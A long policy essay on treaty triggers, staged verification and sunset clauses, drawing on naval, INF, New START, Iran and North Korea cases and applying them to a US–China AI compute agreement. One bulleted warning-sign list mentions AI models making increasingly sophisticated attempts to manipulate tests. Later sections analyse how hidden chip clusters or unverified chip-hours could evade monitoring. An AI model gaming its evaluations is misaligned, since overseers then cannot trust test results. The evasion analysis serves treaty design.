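The first trigger was automatic. If any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns by 1 April 1937, the limit would become 16 inches. The Japanese government refused on 27 March, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and within days the higher limit applied to both Britain and the United States. The US Navy had prepared for this by designing its next two battleships to fit either gun, and it switched to the larger one that year. Britain, which had made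 no such preparation, had already begun building ships with 14-inch guns and kept them.

The second trigger, Article 25, was discretionary. It let each party depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required, but only if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them. The departing party had to state exactly how far it would depart and why, then consult the others for three months about keeping departures to a minimum.

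Britain hoped never to use the clause and, according to a State Department telegram, planned to ask Japan to do nothing that would make other powers invoke it and bring down the whole treaty system. Another State Department telegram reported that foreign naval attachés in Tokyo already suspected that Japan would build battleships of up to 50,000 tons. *Time* wrote that Britain, France and the United States formally asked Japan in February 1938 about reports of 46,000-ton ships. According to *Events Leading Up to World War II*, Japan declined on 12 February to reveal its plans, saying that no fair disarmament treaty yet bound it.

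The United States wanted to act but could not prove that the event in Article 25 had happened. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Cordell Hull (1938) admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and argued instead that Japan's refusal to provide information affected American security. The three governments went ahead under Article 25. Japan had in fact laid the keel of the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

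Each government used its freedom differently. France said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, according to *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from April 1938. Hull initially wanted no upper limit. One participant in the talks warned that without one, continental navies would build more ships, perhaps eventually including smaller kinds, according to a State Department telegram. Admiral Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, said the delay in announcing new limits was extremely embarrassing for Britain because of its naval agreements with Germany and Russia. Washington agreed to some limit largely because of British arguments, according to a later State Department telegram. Hull set 45,000 tons as the lowest figure he could accept, according to *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. The three governments signed a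 protocol with that figure on 30 June 1938. Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard (1938).

The treaty therefore survived the trigger, though only until war broke out in 1939. Because the parties had to consult and specify their departures, they replaced one limit with another instead of abandoning limits. The response was late and too small. Over a year passed between the first suspicions and the new limit, and the United States did not lay the keel of its first 45,000-ton battleship until June 1940. The ship entered service in 1943, more than a year after the Yamato. Japanese naval circles, quoted in *Navy Strength*, said that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships, which it was already doing. A cheater can blame its own breach on the response, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which came first.

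An AI agreement could avoid Hull's difficulty by making refusal of information itself a trigger. If one country turned inspectors away from a declared data centre, the agreement would release the other from part of the cap, even if nobody could prove that the first had trained a forbidden model. But an honest country may also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets, so the release should start small and grow if the refusal continues.

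### Suspension under treaty law

If a treaty has no trigger of its own, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies a default. It lets a party to a bilateral treaty end or suspend it, wholly or in part, if the other commits a material breach. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. When a breach of a multilateral treaty radically changes every party's position, as it might under a disarmament treaty, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations. Under Article 65, a party must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. China has joined the convention, and the United States has not ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

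The convention leaves the first judgement to the injured state and sets no schedule of responses. It also helps little with a series of small violations, none of which may be material. The larger difficulty for AI is that the US–China understandings so far are political statements, so there is no treaty to suspend under Article 60.

The United States took many years to respond to the Russian missile that ended the INF treaty. By the American account, Russia started testing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in the late 2000s. The treaty banned such missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia, in this account, tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one, so that each test looked permissible even though the missile was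 banned. American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations.

The United States declared a material breach in December 2018, suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Russia suspended its own obligations within a day of the American announcement. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. More than five years passed between the first private complaint and the American suspension.

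Part of the delay arose because the parties could discuss a violation in a joint commission or leave the treaty, but the treaty listed no smaller penalties. Another obstacle was that much of the evidence was secret. NATO did not formally support the finding of material breach until December 2018. Roberts had described similar problems in 2001: allies distrusted some American accusations, and countries that a breach did not threaten had little interest in punishing it. The United States was quicker to restart its own missile program. The treaty allowed research on a comparable missile, which American officials had announced in 2017, and the United States tested one 16 days after the treaty ended. Fielding launchers took about three more years.

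The United States, the faithful party, probably suffered only a limited military loss, because its aircraft and ships could carry missiles of similar range throughout the delay. It might not have tolerated such a long delay if the missile had threatened its ability to retaliate.

The United States responded with small, matching measures when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February, citing American support for Ukraine, but his government said it would keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In March it stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly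 data, and from June it withheld most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these measures as proportionate and reversible.

Both sides said they would respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times, but saw no large-scale violation. The proportionate response therefore helped to preserve the limits, the most important part of the treaty. But it did not bring the inspectors back, roughly as Iklé would have predicted for a response that only restores the balance between the two sides. Russia probably also lost less from it than the United States did, since the American government publishes far more about its nuclear forces. In AI, a mutual halt to data-sharing would probably hurt a country more if it depended more on official disclosures to follow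 the other's laboratories.

### The Iran snapback

A snapback restores suspended penalties after a breach, without a new agreement. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal needed one that would work despite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If restoring sanctions had required a Council vote, Russia or China could have blocked it. Under Resolution 2231, once a participant in the deal complained of significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, so a single permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution.

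The first attempt to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback process failed because of a dispute over who could start it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but claimed in August 2020 that it could still start the process as an original participant. Thirteen of the other 14 UN Security Council members disagreed, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay it if Iran returned to talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27–28 September, three weeks before the snapback provision would have expired.

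The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, in that no veto stopped it and the last stage took only a month. But this was six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in 2019. The process was automatic only once a government had decided to start it, and the Europeans had hesitated because they feared losing what remained of the deal. Meanwhile, Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The restored sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance, and they could not remove the uranium or Iran's knowledge of how to make it. Russia and China called the sanctions legally void, which weakened their effect, and Iran threatened to end its latest arrangement with inspectors.

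### Warning signs, brakes and throttling

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a different kind of trigger. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once ran Israel's authority against money laundering, wants Washington and Beijing to agree in advance on signs that AI is approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards can keep up. Her examples include:

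- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing
- practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

When the signs appear, specified development steps would slow or pause. The trigger need not be a breach, so neither government has to accuse the other. Because the response restrains the parties instead of releasing them, a false alarm would cause an unnecessary pause rather than end the agreement.

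The proposal leaves a difficult choice about whose warning signs count. If each country brakes only when its own systems show them, the leader will usually have to brake first, and its rival can catch up in the meantime. If both must brake when either country's systems show them, China would have to stop because of American progress, and might suspect Washington of timing the alarm to protect its lead. Most of the signs would also appear first inside a company, which could avoid an alarm by not running the tests that would reveal them. Rising use of computing power is easier for outsiders to notice. A party that ignores the brake breaches the agreement, so the agreement would still need a second trigger to release the other party. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that compliance makes strategic sense.

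In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. This pressure would come before there was a deal to breach. China could end it by joining the deal, and would presumably have to keep restraining itself to prevent its return.

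Suppose the United States relaxed its chip export controls when China joined a pacing deal, and the controls returned 30 days after a complaint unless both governments agreed to leave them relaxed. Penalties would then return by default, as in the Iran snapback. But this would stop only future sales, and China would keep the chips it had already bought. Small shipments tied to each period of compliance would limit that loss, but they would also make the deal less attractive to Chinese companies, which could not plan a large data centre around a supply that might end in a month.

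The threat also has to be credible. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American technology controls as at a crossroads between bargaining with China and robust enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. Beijing has little reason to offer restraint in return for looser controls if it expects them to loosen anyway, and no reason if it expects them to tighten whatever it does. It could also answer throttling with its own controls on materials such as rare earths, so both governments would have to decide in advance how far such an exchange could go.

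### Clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

Some AI companies' safety frameworks make their commitments depend partly on what rivals do. These frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what safeguards it requires before going further. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI is first supposed to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether others adopt similar ones.

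Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a comparable clause. The company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The promise to delay development now applies mainly when Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, so the company needs no trigger to release it from that promise when it thinks it is behind.

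The argument for these clauses is that a careful company should not lose customers and influence while a careless one exposes the public to the same danger anyway. That argument is stronger for some promises than for others. A company that slowed its training while a rival did not can recover some of its lost position by speeding up again. But dropping safeguards against the misuse of its model for biological weapons protects no one from the rival's model. It adds a second dangerous model and reduces only the company's commercial losses.

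One defector can also release many others. Suppose five developers have such clauses, and each has a 10 per cent chance a year of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent, and with ten developers it is 65 per cent. The defector may never have promised anything, as with Japan in 1938. A Chinese company that published the weights of a dangerous model could release American companies from their safeguards without breaching any commitment. Each American company could then truthfully say that it had added little to the existing risk, even though together they had added a lot. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows the decline in safeguards but does not set a minimum, because the standard still depends on the least careful developer.

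These clauses also let the company that gains from relaxing its safeguards decide whether the triggering event has happened. The naval treaty let interested governments make that judgment too, but it required them to give notice, specify how they would depart from the treaty, and consult before acting. A company could likewise name the rival's model, ask its embedded evaluators to confirm its comparison of the two models, and relax only the safeguard that the rival's model had made pointless. It could also commit to restoring that safeguard on a fixed date unless the evaluators found that the rival's model still lacked it.

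## Steps that take effect only after verification

A trigger releases the faithful party from its commitment only after its rival has cheated, and by then the faithful party may already have lost something. Negotiators can schedule verification earlier, so that each side has to take its next step only after inspectors have confirmed the other side's last one.

Suppose that in each round one country must switch off 1,000 machines, inspectors check that it has, and a second country then pays it $100 million. If the first country fakes the shutdown and the inspectors notice, the second keeps its money and loses only time. The second country is safe only if the inspectors look in the right places. If the second country refuses to pay, the first has gone without 1,000 machines for about a month. The country that moves first therefore bears most of the risk, which it can limit by taking small or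 reversible steps.

### Money in instalments: the interim Iran deal

In November 2013 Iran agreed an interim nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran wanted sanctions relief before it accepted nuclear limits, but the six powers wanted the limits first. *All in the timing* (Belfer Center, 2014), by former White House arms control official Gary Samore, explains the compromise. When the deal took effect on 20 January 2014, both sides took the steps they could reverse within days. For example, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, and the powers suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and car parts.

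The two sides spread the less reversible steps over six months. Iran had to dilute half of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent and turn the rest into an oxide. In return, the powers gave it access to $4.2 billion of its own money, which sanctions had frozen. The White House's schedule, reproduced in USIP's *White House* (2014), divided the money into eight payments:

- Six payments of $550 million ran from 1 February to 20 July. The last one depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had met all its commitments.
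- Two payments of $450 million depended on the dilution. Iran could have the first on 1 March if inspectors confirmed that the work was half done, and the second on 15 April if they confirmed that it was complete.

If Iran had left the deal on 16 April, it would have kept $2.55 billion, but it would already have diluted the uranium. It would also have lost the remaining payments and any chance of recovering the roughly $100 billion it still could not access.

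Frequent payments required frequent inspections, so the deal gave the IAEA daily access to Iran's two enrichment plants, which it had been visiting every few weeks. By July 2014 the IAEA and the American government judged that Iran had done what it promised, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014). The parties extended the deal for four months and released another $2.8 billion, at the same monthly rate as before. Iran agreed to turn 25 kilograms of the oxide into reactor fuel, which would be harder to use for a bomb. Further extensions kept the arrangement going until January 2016, according to the UN (2016).

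### Implementation Day, January 2016

The full deal of 2015 required larger steps from both sides. Its timetable, in EEAS's *Annex V*, separated Adoption Day, when the deal came into effect, from Implementation Day, when sanctions ended. The parties began their legal and practical preparations on Adoption Day. The European Union was to adopt a regulation, and the American president to issue waivers, that would take effect only on Implementation Day, once the IAEA had verified Iran's cuts. Nobody would have to negotiate or vote on the main relief after the inspectors reported, so the decision time was close to zero.

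On 16 January 2016, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had taken each required measure, including those that lengthened its breakout time to about a year. Iran had cut the centrifuges at its main plant from more than 16,000 to 5,060 (Davenport, *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*, 2016). It had also filled the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. The UN, the European Union and the United States lifted or waived their nuclear sanctions the same day.

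In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini complained that the inspectors had produced a checklist with few details of how Iran had complied, but they accepted that the limits were in place. Outsiders need more detail to check an inspectors' report, but the inspected country will usually want to publish less.

Confirming a cut once does not show that it will last, so the inspectors also needed continuous monitoring. The IAEA used a new device that measured enrichment inside the pipes around the clock. Davenport reported that the older method, sending samples to a laboratory, could take three weeks.

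A later round of relief did not depend entirely on verification. The six powers had agreed to provide it eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.

Iran was the exposed party in this deal because it had to make nearly all its cuts before the main sanctions ended. The Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* notes that the United States left in 2018 despite Iran's verified compliance. Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges, but it could not recover the lost years of enrichment or easily repair the reactor vessel. The snapback protected the powers if Iran cheated, but Iran had no equally strong way to hold Washington to the deal.

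### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994–2003

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons. The *Agreed Framework* (1994) also tied steps to one another, but it put the most important inspections near the end.

| When | What North Korea owed | What the United States and its partners owed |
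|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, under IAEA monitoring | Nothing further, having given written assurances |
| Within three months | Lower barriers to trade | Lower barriers to trade and start oil deliveries |
| Target of six months | Accept inspections at sites outside the freeze once a reactor contract existed | Conclude the contract |
| With much of the reactor project built | Satisfy the IAEA about all its nuclear material, past and present | Deliver key nuclear components afterwards |
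| Target of 2003 | Finish dismantling the frozen plants | Finish the reactors |

The fourth step mattered most, because the CIA thought North Korea had failed to account for enough plutonium for one or two weapons. The IAEA needed three or four years for this work. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, Washington pressed North Korea to start early. But North Korea was not yet obliged to, as Albright acknowledged in a talk.

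Every delay in building the reactors also delayed the inspections. KEDO, the international consortium responsible for the project, took almost 14 months to conclude the reactor contract, which it signed in December 1995. Builders broke ground only in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later. By then nobody expected a working reactor before 2008.

In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was also trying to enrich uranium, at sites that the freeze did not cover. American officials said that North Korea admitted this at a meeting in October. North Korea denied making the admission, though it later acknowledged the programme. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen plants, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing from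 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and ended the project in 2006.

The design did limit the American loss. The partners never delivered the key nuclear components, and the plutonium plants stayed frozen for eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, estimated that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. But the agreement let North Korea keep its spent reactor fuel, sealed in containers, until the components began to arrive. The fuel held enough plutonium for several weapons, and North Korea still had it when the agreement collapsed. The interim Iran deal was safer for the countries negotiating with Iran because it dealt with the most worrying material in the first six months.

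The response to the uranium programme also released North Korea from the plutonium freeze. A smaller response might have preserved the freeze, but some American officials did not want that. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence about the programme "the hammer I had been looking for". When a step depends on confirmation, officials who dislike the deal can use any doubt about compliance as a reason to end it.

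### When inspections reveal too much

Both arrangements assumed that the inspected country could safely let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is often untrue, and that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but they may also show the other side where to attack or how to win an arms race.

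In their model, one state can secretly arm and the other tries to detect it. With invented numbers, suppose a secret programme costs 2 in each period and has a one-in-five chance of success, which would be worth 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, an attempt brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 8.8. Suppose also that the agreement saves the two sides 15 between them, all of which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater forfeits this reward if it succeeds, because success is visible, or if monitors catch it first. If the monitors catch a share p of failed attempts, the state complies when

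0.9 × 15 × (0.2 + 0.8p) ≥ 8.8

The monitors must therefore catch at least 57 per cent of violations. If a successful violation were worth only 40, catching 23 per cent would be enough. This is why a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, under which a few hidden weapons would matter far more.

If satellites and spies can reach the minimum detection rate of 57 per cent, the two sides need no inspectors. If they cannot, the inspected state has to open its sites, but only up to the point where the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If that point came at a detection rate of 70 per cent, any rate between 57 and 70 would work. If it came at 50 per cent, below the minimum, no agreement would be possible.

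Iraq in the 1990s is one of the paper's examples. Iraq had given up its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so the visits could have helped it kill him. He obstructed the inspectors, and Washington took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Better equipment can sometimes verify compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later developed a sensor for one Soviet missile plant that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman think this helped make the INF treaty possible. They also suggest that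 a third party trusted by both sides could report only whether a state is complying.

AI seems harder to inspect than missiles because the same building may serve customers, train commercial models and do military work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines inspectors who check whether a training run stayed below a limit. The number of chips, their connections and their workloads might show these inspectors how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how a company trains its best models. Even a series of short summaries could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Better analysis of monitoring data would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets, so a government may respond by sharing less.

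*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that limits on superintelligence might work even with an imperfect balance between transparency and secrecy. China may find the same inspections more threatening than the United States does because its government publishes less, but American companies probably have more technical secrets that a rival would want to copy.

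### What inspectors could confirm about AI

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement shows how much inspectors might have to confirm. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach small companies and university departments.

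A cluster of sixteen chips could finish a training run that requires approval in about a week, so its owner could carry out one unapproved run after another without the inspectors knowing. A hundred such clusters working together at full efficiency could finish a prohibited run in the same time. In practice, exchanging data would slow them down, though developers are getting better at training across separate sites.

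*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two main tasks: checking that declared computing was used as claimed, and checking that nobody is using undeclared computing. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient on its own. Three rely on devices in or around the chips, and three rely on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods and adds site visits and limits on the connections between chips.

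| Method | What it could confirm | What it could miss | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits and cameras | Number of chips at declared sites | Hidden sites; what running chips are doing | Layout and size of the site | Available now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | What it is doing; a false signal from a stolen key | Little except location | Simple versions in about a year; tamper-resistant ones later |
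| Security features in chips (layer 1) | A record of what each chip did | Work on chips with secret flaws | Potentially everything, unless the analysis is confidential | Needs research and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the network between chips (layer 2) | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | Data about models, unless the analysis is confidential | Needs research; strongest versions need new hardware |
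| Power meters and other sensors (layer 3) | Whether declared work explains a site's total use | Small extra runs within the margin of error | Activity levels, and code if inspectors repeat some of the work | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Limits on outside connections | That small groups of chips cannot join in one large run | A run that fits inside one group | Little, since inspectors need no access to code | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
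| Whistleblowers and interviews (layers 4 and 5) | Hidden sites, false records or secret research | Anything known only to a few loyal people | Unrelated secrets that staff know | Available now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence (layer 6) | Some of all the above | Well-hidden activity | Whatever spies can find | Available now |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers based on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in may provide some experience, though they are not trying to catch a hostile state.

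Cameras and visits can confirm that a chip is switched off, which is much easier than confirming that a working chip is doing only what its owner says. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for checking working chips, called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips do, inspectors check the records, and the owner shows that the unexplained time is too short for a violation.

The margin for error is very small under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 99 per cent of them, 720,000 remain unverified. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP, or one run at the limit every month. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, those chip-hours would cover only about 1 per cent of a run at the limit.

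Limiting connections has a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links outside. The slow links can carry answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across groups. But at the same speed, one group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months, so the method would support a high limit better than a low one.

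Some newer proposals try to reduce the need for trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both governments have to trust. The record would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, so inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

### Hidden sites and research

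The methods for declared sites protect a faithful party only if its rival has declared enough of its chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should mainly follow chips through the supply chain, because few factories can make them and secret data centres may be hard to find. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers which checks on a chip's location, owner and use could be working in about a year. The checks are meant for American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help with international agreements. Export rules would presumably not cover chips that Chinese companies make and sell at home, so China would have to open that supply chain to inspectors itself.

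*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that states could detect a hidden site containing the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. It bases this estimate on a single analysis of public information, and warns that researchers have hardly studied active concealment. A site of that size could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in little more than a day. Inspectors might well find the site within a few months of construction, but the owner could copy the finished model elsewhere before they arrived.

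Counting chips also reveals little about research. A researcher can test a small idea on a few chips, and an inspector would probably have trouble distinguishing the test from permitted work. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit some research on better training methods, and their draft relies largely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores methods for enforcing such a ban and cautions that its findings could also help people evade the rules.

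### A joint paper from Chinese and Western researchers

Most of this work comes from American and European researchers, and Chinese officials may not trust devices that Americans design. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is useful partly because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. It discusses how to turn a broad goal into a specific claim that somebody can check. For example, "no dangerous training" is too vague to verify, but it could be narrowed to "these 5,000 chips stayed off in March."

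The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. According to the paper, some methods are more mature than others, and practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of governments and companies. Neither government has publicly adopted its ideas.

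### Is there anything like naval tonnage to count?

Shortly before the May 2026 summit, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argued that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing that restricts it. The paper says that counting a model's parameters does not show how capable it is, and that a research programme that keeps a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. It concludes that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" and that a binding agreement would favour whichever side cheated. It cites Japan's exit from the naval treaties and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme as examples.

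The objection is right about research and capability, but computing power leaves physical evidence. Daley calls a large training run a fairly visible industrial event that produces evidence before the model is finished. Coe and Vaynman likewise say the naval treaties succeeded because spies could count large warships without help from inspectors.

Tonnage was also a less reliable measure than R Street suggests, since in 1938 Washington could not prove the size of Japan's new battleships. Tonnage still gave other governments useful warning because a battleship took years to build. Chips give less warning because a country can switch them from permitted to forbidden work without moving them. Like a count of shipyards, a count of chips shows how much a country could build but not what it is building.

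Chip counts are a poor basis for a total ban but a better one for modest steps. A country that hides 5 per cent of its chips can easily break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if both sides have agreed just to switch off a tenth of their chips, hiding 5 per cent gives the cheater only a modest advantage.

### Which AI steps could wait for verification now?

The United States and China could already make some steps depend on inspections. Each could declare its data centres with more than 10,000 chips, and inspectors could spend a month counting the chips at a sample of them. If the counts matched, both sides would switch off and seal a tenth of their declared chips on the same day, much as the parties to the Iran deal acted together on Implementation Day. They would seal a second tenth three months later if the first seals were still intact. A faithful party would lose the use of the first tenth until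 it decided to remove the seals, which would take a few days, but it could not take back the locations it had disclosed.

The inspectors in this example would not need to see a model or its code, so neither side would have to reveal its most valuable secrets. The United States could also release a small batch of export licences for chips after each successful count, like the payments to Iran.

Chip location checks could support further steps in about a year if Avellar and Grunewald are right. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design, test and begin fitting one kind of secure monitoring processor to existing chips in under two years. Such equipment could help confirm that a data centre was serving customers rather than training a model. But before relying on it, each government would want its own experts to spend months trying to defeat it.

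Those experts need somewhere to work, and IFP, an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that the US government and industry build hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposed that they use the dialogue with China to prepare for verification. The two countries could make a successful joint test a condition, so that neither had to limit its training until both had tried and failed to cheat the monitors. Nuclear negotiators had a similar arrangement in the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested ways to monitor a test ban, though Daley notes that this took two decades.

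A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to wait for better tools. Inspectors would need to account for nearly all chip-hours at a working data centre and reliably find small hidden clusters, and they cannot yet do either. Limits on research would probably have to wait longest. Interviews might uncover a violation, but finding none for a few months would be weak evidence that a rival's researchers had stopped, and a government would be unwise to stop its own researchers on that basis.

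## Sunset, renewal and withdrawal clauses

A government may suspect for years that its rival is cheating without being able to prove it. A reciprocity trigger that requires proof does not help in that case. But if the commitment ends on a set date, the government can decline to renew it without accusing anyone.

A sunset clause limits how long a party can be stuck in a bad bargain, whether the rival is cheating or the party misjudged the terms. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave early when a change cannot wait for the end date, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. If one party withdraws, a notice period protects the other by warning it while the limits still bind its rival.

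Longer notice gives the remaining party more time to prepare, but it also holds the departing party to limits it now considers dangerous. Suppose a country learns in January that an outsider will open a huge AI data centre in June. The country could leave in April if the notice period were three months, but a 12-month period would bind it until the following January, seven months after the data centre opens.

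### How common these clauses are

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that most had an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on treaty design, gives the share as over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

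Koremenos argues that governments cannot foresee how the gains from an agreement will change, so they may refuse a permanent deal, or sign one and later break it, when they would have kept a shorter one. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that end dates are more likely when uncertainty is high and governments dislike risk, and less likely when end dates are burdensome to use. In an earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), governments learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains and then renegotiate it.

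Her clearest example is the coffee trade, retold in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019). In 1962 coffee exporters had to divide a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. An agreement with an end date satisfied both groups, because each could accept the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Cooperation under these temporary agreements lasted about 25 years.

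China would be in a similar position to the African producers if it expected its chip industry to grow. It would probably reject a permanent cap that kept the United States ahead, but might accept the same cap for two years. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, similarly argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up more by agreeing to terms that make it harder to withdraw.

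Many agreements also let a party leave early. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, summarises data on a sample of 142 treaties. Of these, 60 per cent had a withdrawal clause, though more than half of the security treaties did not. The usual notice period was six or 12 months, but notice periods tended to be longer where each side had a strong incentive to cheat. Some treaties also barred withdrawal for a period after entry into force. This period tended to be longer where governments worried about going back on their own promises.

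Withdrawal is uncommon but not extraordinary. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted about 1,550 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and members had withdrawn from only 191 of those treaties. The count excludes bilateral treaties, where withdrawal is much more common and ends the whole agreement. A US–China agreement would be bilateral, at least at first, so the multilateral figures probably understate its risk of withdrawal.

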